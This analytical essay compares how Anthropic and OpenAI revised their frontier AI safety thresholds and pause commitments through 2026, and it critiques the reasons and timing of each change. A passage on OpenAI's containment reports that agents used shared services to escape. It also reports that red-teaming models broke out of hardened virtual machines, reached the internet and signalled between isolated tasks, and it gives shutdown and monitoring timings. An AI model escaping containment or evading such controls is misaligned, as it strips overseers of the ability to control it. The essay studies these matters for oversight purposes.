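| August 2026 | OpenAI extends monitoring and containment in training | Incident, and Astra's abilities | Tightened in practice |

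Developers have both tightened and loosened bounds after changing their view of a threat. The revisions they attributed to measurement, feasibility or rivals all loosened the bound or left it roughly where it was. Finding a requirement too hard to meet is only a reason to loosen it. But a company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold could set a lower one that is easier to measure. Anthropic accepts in its current policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research may be sensible, but it did not add any.

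### Anthropic's thresholds for autonomous AI

Anthropic has changed its thresholds for what AI can do by itself in five revisions. The original threshold, from 2023, concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself to new computers, get the resources it needs and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them.

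According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company chose the original level partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that abilities at that level did not call for its ASL-3 safeguards. Replacing a placeholder after learning more is reasonable, but Anthropic gave its conclusion without the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell what it had learned.

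The same revision added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, because progress might become too fast and unpredictable for the company to test for new dangers in time. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing with improvements in methods.

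Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. It argued that thresholds do not naturally fall into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new approach may well organise the work better, but the old promise had required Anthropic to describe the next danger in advance.

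The February 2026 policy dropped the entry-level threshold. A separate threshold for AI in high-stakes settings now covers sabotage risk, and the research threshold covers only full automation or dramatic acceleration.

### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic's February wording described AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI's overall abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the growth of AI's overall abilities.

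The company's example starts with an ordinary year in which developers use three times as much computing and make their methods three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give

9 × 9 = 81

so doubling the rate of progress means something like an 81-fold scaleup in a single year.

This is much more demanding than doubling the pace of research. If methods improved at twice the usual pace while computing grew as before, the year's scaleup would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is only a year and a half of ordinary progress. Reaching 81-fold with the same growth in computing would require methods to improve 27-fold in a year, which would ordinarily take three years. For anyone who had read the February wording as a claim about productivity, the April wording set a much higher threshold. Anthropic presented the change on its policy page as a clarification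 that did not significantly alter the substance. It took largely the same view in the changelog, but acknowledged there that the new definition "involves some substantive changes".

Under the current policy, a model can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is the doubling in pace, which Anthropic must either observe or expect. Anthropic compares the pace with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

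In July, Anthropic specified that a case raised in its discussions would not meet the threshold. In this case, good ideas become harder to find, so that progress without AI would fall from ninefold a year to threefold, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, since ninefold progress is two years of threefold progress. Anthropic excludes the case because the overall rate has not changed, and whatever was slowing progress might go on cancelling out the help from AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which Anthropic admits has been hard to define precisely.

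The exclusion makes sense for that purpose but less so for theft, because a model that sharply speeds up research is just as valuable to a thief even if Anthropic's own progress has slowed for other reasons. A thief with plenty of computing power might get the acceleration that Anthropic did not.

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses the research threshold, and that label helps determine when outside review is required and when Anthropic must delay its work. A narrower threshold therefore postpones those duties too.

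Outside reviewers have been less confident than Anthropic in its assessments of its models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February argument did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

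Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Zinner, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold, and soon afterwards it decided that it had. It made this decision four months after the July rewording, which may have delayed the decision but did not prevent it.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1*, 2025).

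Anthropic had hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards, that other companies would copy it, and that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. The company says the first two hopes largely came true but the third did not. Models reached a "zone of ambiguity" in which Anthropic could show neither that they were safe nor that they were dangerous, so its findings were a weak argument for new laws.

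The remaining problem was that Anthropic expected some of the safeguards for later models might be impossible for one company to implement. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet achievable. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it openly changed the promise instead, which was more honest.

Its collective action argument is that total risk depends on every developer, so a careful one that stops may leave the world worse off. Suppose three companies have equally capable models. Two have weak safeguards, and each adds a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. The careful one adds 0.2%. If it stops, that 0.2% goes away, but its customers and researchers move to the other two. Total risk still goes up if this raises the other two companies' combined risk of 2% by more than a tenth.

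But the old policy required Anthropic to stop only when its own safeguards fell short. In that situation, it might be adding 1% risk a year like the other developers, and their combined risk would have to rise by half to cancel out the benefit of Anthropic stopping. The argument is therefore weakest in the case the old policy covered. Anthropic can reply that the example leaves out the loss of its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence the other developers. Nobody knows how large that loss would be. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

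Anthropic now publishes its own plans, as distinct from its advice to the industry, mainly in a "roadmap" of goals. It grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on October 6, almost three months early, the company met its goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. This is an improvement in testing, though Anthropic set the goal, wrote the comparison and graded the result.

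When industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, the company must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help to choose the board.

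### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
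| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

This list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no significant lead and cannot show that every competitor has contained the risk, so it has no duty to delay. A single careless company releases it from the promise to match the others, however careful the rest are. The standard of proof also matters, because companies keep much of their safety work secret and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

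GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* defends the rewrite on balance, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company would not keep. It adds that whether the change does any good will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that a company's own plans can differ from what it wants everyone to do. Mowshowitz also welcomes the recommendation that security should hold against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

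A critic could reply to GovAI that a commitment is most useful when it is inconvenient, because staff who want to delay a model can cite it. A rule that the company may rewrite as soon as it becomes inconvenient gives them little support. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to the old policy, which Anthropic could also rewrite.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company held back its latest model to develop protections against unauthorised hacking. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day, Amodei argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

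Anthropic has shown that it will delay a release without a rule forcing it to. It has also shown that one company can wait at least six weeks while others carry on, which weakens the case for removing the rule. But six weeks is short, and delaying a release sets a company back less than stopping training. Anthropic has not said how much progress it would consider enough.

### OpenAI's changes of April 2025

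OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because persuasion did not meet the criteria for a tracked danger. The company had introduced those criteria in the same revision, so they show only that the change was consistent with the rest of the new document, not whether it was right.

Persuasion was also the risk on which OpenAI's models had come relatively close to being blocked from release. In August 2024, the company narrowly rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion, one level below the High rating that would have barred its release under the framework of the time. The model was still some way from High, and how convincing a model's essays are is a poor measure of its effect on an election, so OpenAI could reasonably doubt that the rating measured anything catastrophic. But it could also have kept the category and looked for a better test, as Google did when it labelled its manipulation threshold exploratory.

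The same revision allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

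These conditions are better than nothing, and the public announcement is the most valuable, because it would let others object. The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's equally capable model stops 50%. Most attackers will use the rival's model, so OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60%, still above the rival's, and argue that total risk had barely changed. If the rival later improved to 90%, OpenAI's model would become the easier one to misuse, but the conditions would only require OpenAI to get back above 90%, not to return to 95%.

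OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its bound if a competitor has weak safeguards, while Anthropic's promises can lead it to raise its bound if competitors have strong ones. Both companies have to judge their competitors' safeguards without inside access, and both have a commercial interest in what they conclude.

### Revisions after an incident

OpenAI's August 2026 revision is the clearest case of an incident changing a bound, although OpenAI cited early evidence about Astra as well as the attack on Hugging Face. It promised a broader approach that would extend beyond the Preparedness Framework. The new version is meant to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and to take more account of the settings in which models operate.

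OpenAI made some changes without waiting for a new document. It redesigned its research systems so that breaking into one task or service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks, which is much the same idea as the single-failure criterion for nuclear plants. It also removed shared services that agents might exploit, because agents had used such services to get out before the July attack.

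OpenAI then described its new practices in a series of posts:

- In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, the company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.
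- In OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, it described offline environments for training and testing. It had used its strongest models to attack them, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.
- On November 9 it introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which appears in the list of posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

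*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports figures from a further post of November 18 on OpenAI's safeguards at each stage from training to release. If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research workloads, the company can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That is a large improvement, but when work does not stop automatically, someone still has to give the instruction, and OpenAI's August rule allowed up to an hour for an alert and a decision.

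By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework, and it had used the existing one when it rated Astra Critical in September. OpenAI's actual safeguards now go well beyond those in the framework that is supposed to require them, which is better than falling short of it. But a blog post only describes what a company does at the time, so OpenAI could drop these safeguards without formally revising anything.

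It is also uncertain who will write the new version. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that research leaders for each area report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to both accounts, senior staff in different teams now handle biology and cybersecurity. This split could bring more expertise to each danger, but it makes it easier to miss problems that span several, such as agents that combine hacking with deception.

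### Comparison with nuclear revisions

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards. No outsider can make either company reconsider a bound. The closest thing to such a power is at Anthropic, where the Trust has been able to demand an external review of a risk report since April 2026, but the company does not have to change a threshold if the review is critical.

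The NRC's commissioners also make the final decision on their rules. But anyone can petition them to change a rule, they normally have to publish a proposal and respond to comments before adopting it, and opponents can challenge the result in court. Campaigners sued over the 2007 rule on attackers and lost, but the agency had to defend its reasons before judges.

Anthropic does well at publishing its reasons for revisions. Its changelog is more informative than anything the NRC could release about the number of attackers it assumes, and Anthropic provides marked-up copies of most of the recent versions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on each of the two thresholds changed that year. Anthropic differs from the NRC mainly in timing. It promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may first see a change when it is too late to comment.

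The timing of some changes looks suspicious as well:

| Change | What was close at the time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic leaves out sophisticated insiders, May 14, 2025 | It released its first model under ASL-3 eight days later |
| Anthropic drops the entry-level research threshold, February 24, 2026 | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out this threshold was becoming harder |
| Anthropic rewrites the novel-weapons threshold, May 26, 2026 | It was assessing Claude Opus 4.8 that spring |
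| Anthropic narrows the research threshold, July 8, 2026 | METR thinks that the models of July 15 may already have crossed the early warning threshold |

The timing of these changes may be innocent. Nobody worries much about a threshold's exact wording while every model is far below it, so staff are likely to find the ambiguities just as a model approaches. But if that were the only reason for the changes, some of them should have made the threshold stricter, and all four probably made the bound less demanding. If either direction were equally likely, the chance of all four going that way would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Four cases from one company are too few to prove anything, and the weapons change also lowered the severity a weapon must have, but the pattern is a good reason to look closely at the next such change.

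Anthropic's later behaviour is some evidence that it was not simply revising its thresholds to avoid meeting them. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model needed it, kept publishing reports about sabotage, and eventually declared that it had met the research threshold.

AI developers can correct a mistaken bound within weeks, but they can also relax one before outsiders have time to object. Nuclear regulation has more often had the opposite problem, with bounds that stayed out of date for years, as they did before Fukushima and after September 2001.

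### Whether the reasons justify the changes

Anthropic and OpenAI gave a reason for each of the main changes discussed here. Some critics say developers have weakened their commitments without a clear justification, but taken literally, that is mostly wrong for these two companies. It is more useful to ask whether each reason is strong enough to justify the whole change.

The February rewrite made the biggest change and gave the fullest explanation. Anthropic's evidence supports the view that it could not promise SL5 on its own, but does not show that it had to give up every unconditional promise to pause, including those it could have kept with safeguards it already knew how to build.

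Other reasons are weaker, including Anthropic's reason for leaving out the best-placed insiders. The company gave no evidence for deciding that autonomous replication no longer required ASL-3. Its reason for no longer defining each level in advance is about how to group thresholds, and doesn't explain why it dropped the deadline for describing the next level. OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion depends on criteria it had just written.

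The measurement changes are better justified, since the old wording was ambiguous, but they lack a statement of their effect. Whenever developers rewrite a threshold, they could assess their current models under both wordings and publish both results. For the July change, Anthropic would then have had to say whether any of its models met the June version. If none did, its claim that it was only clarifying the threshold would be much easier to believe.
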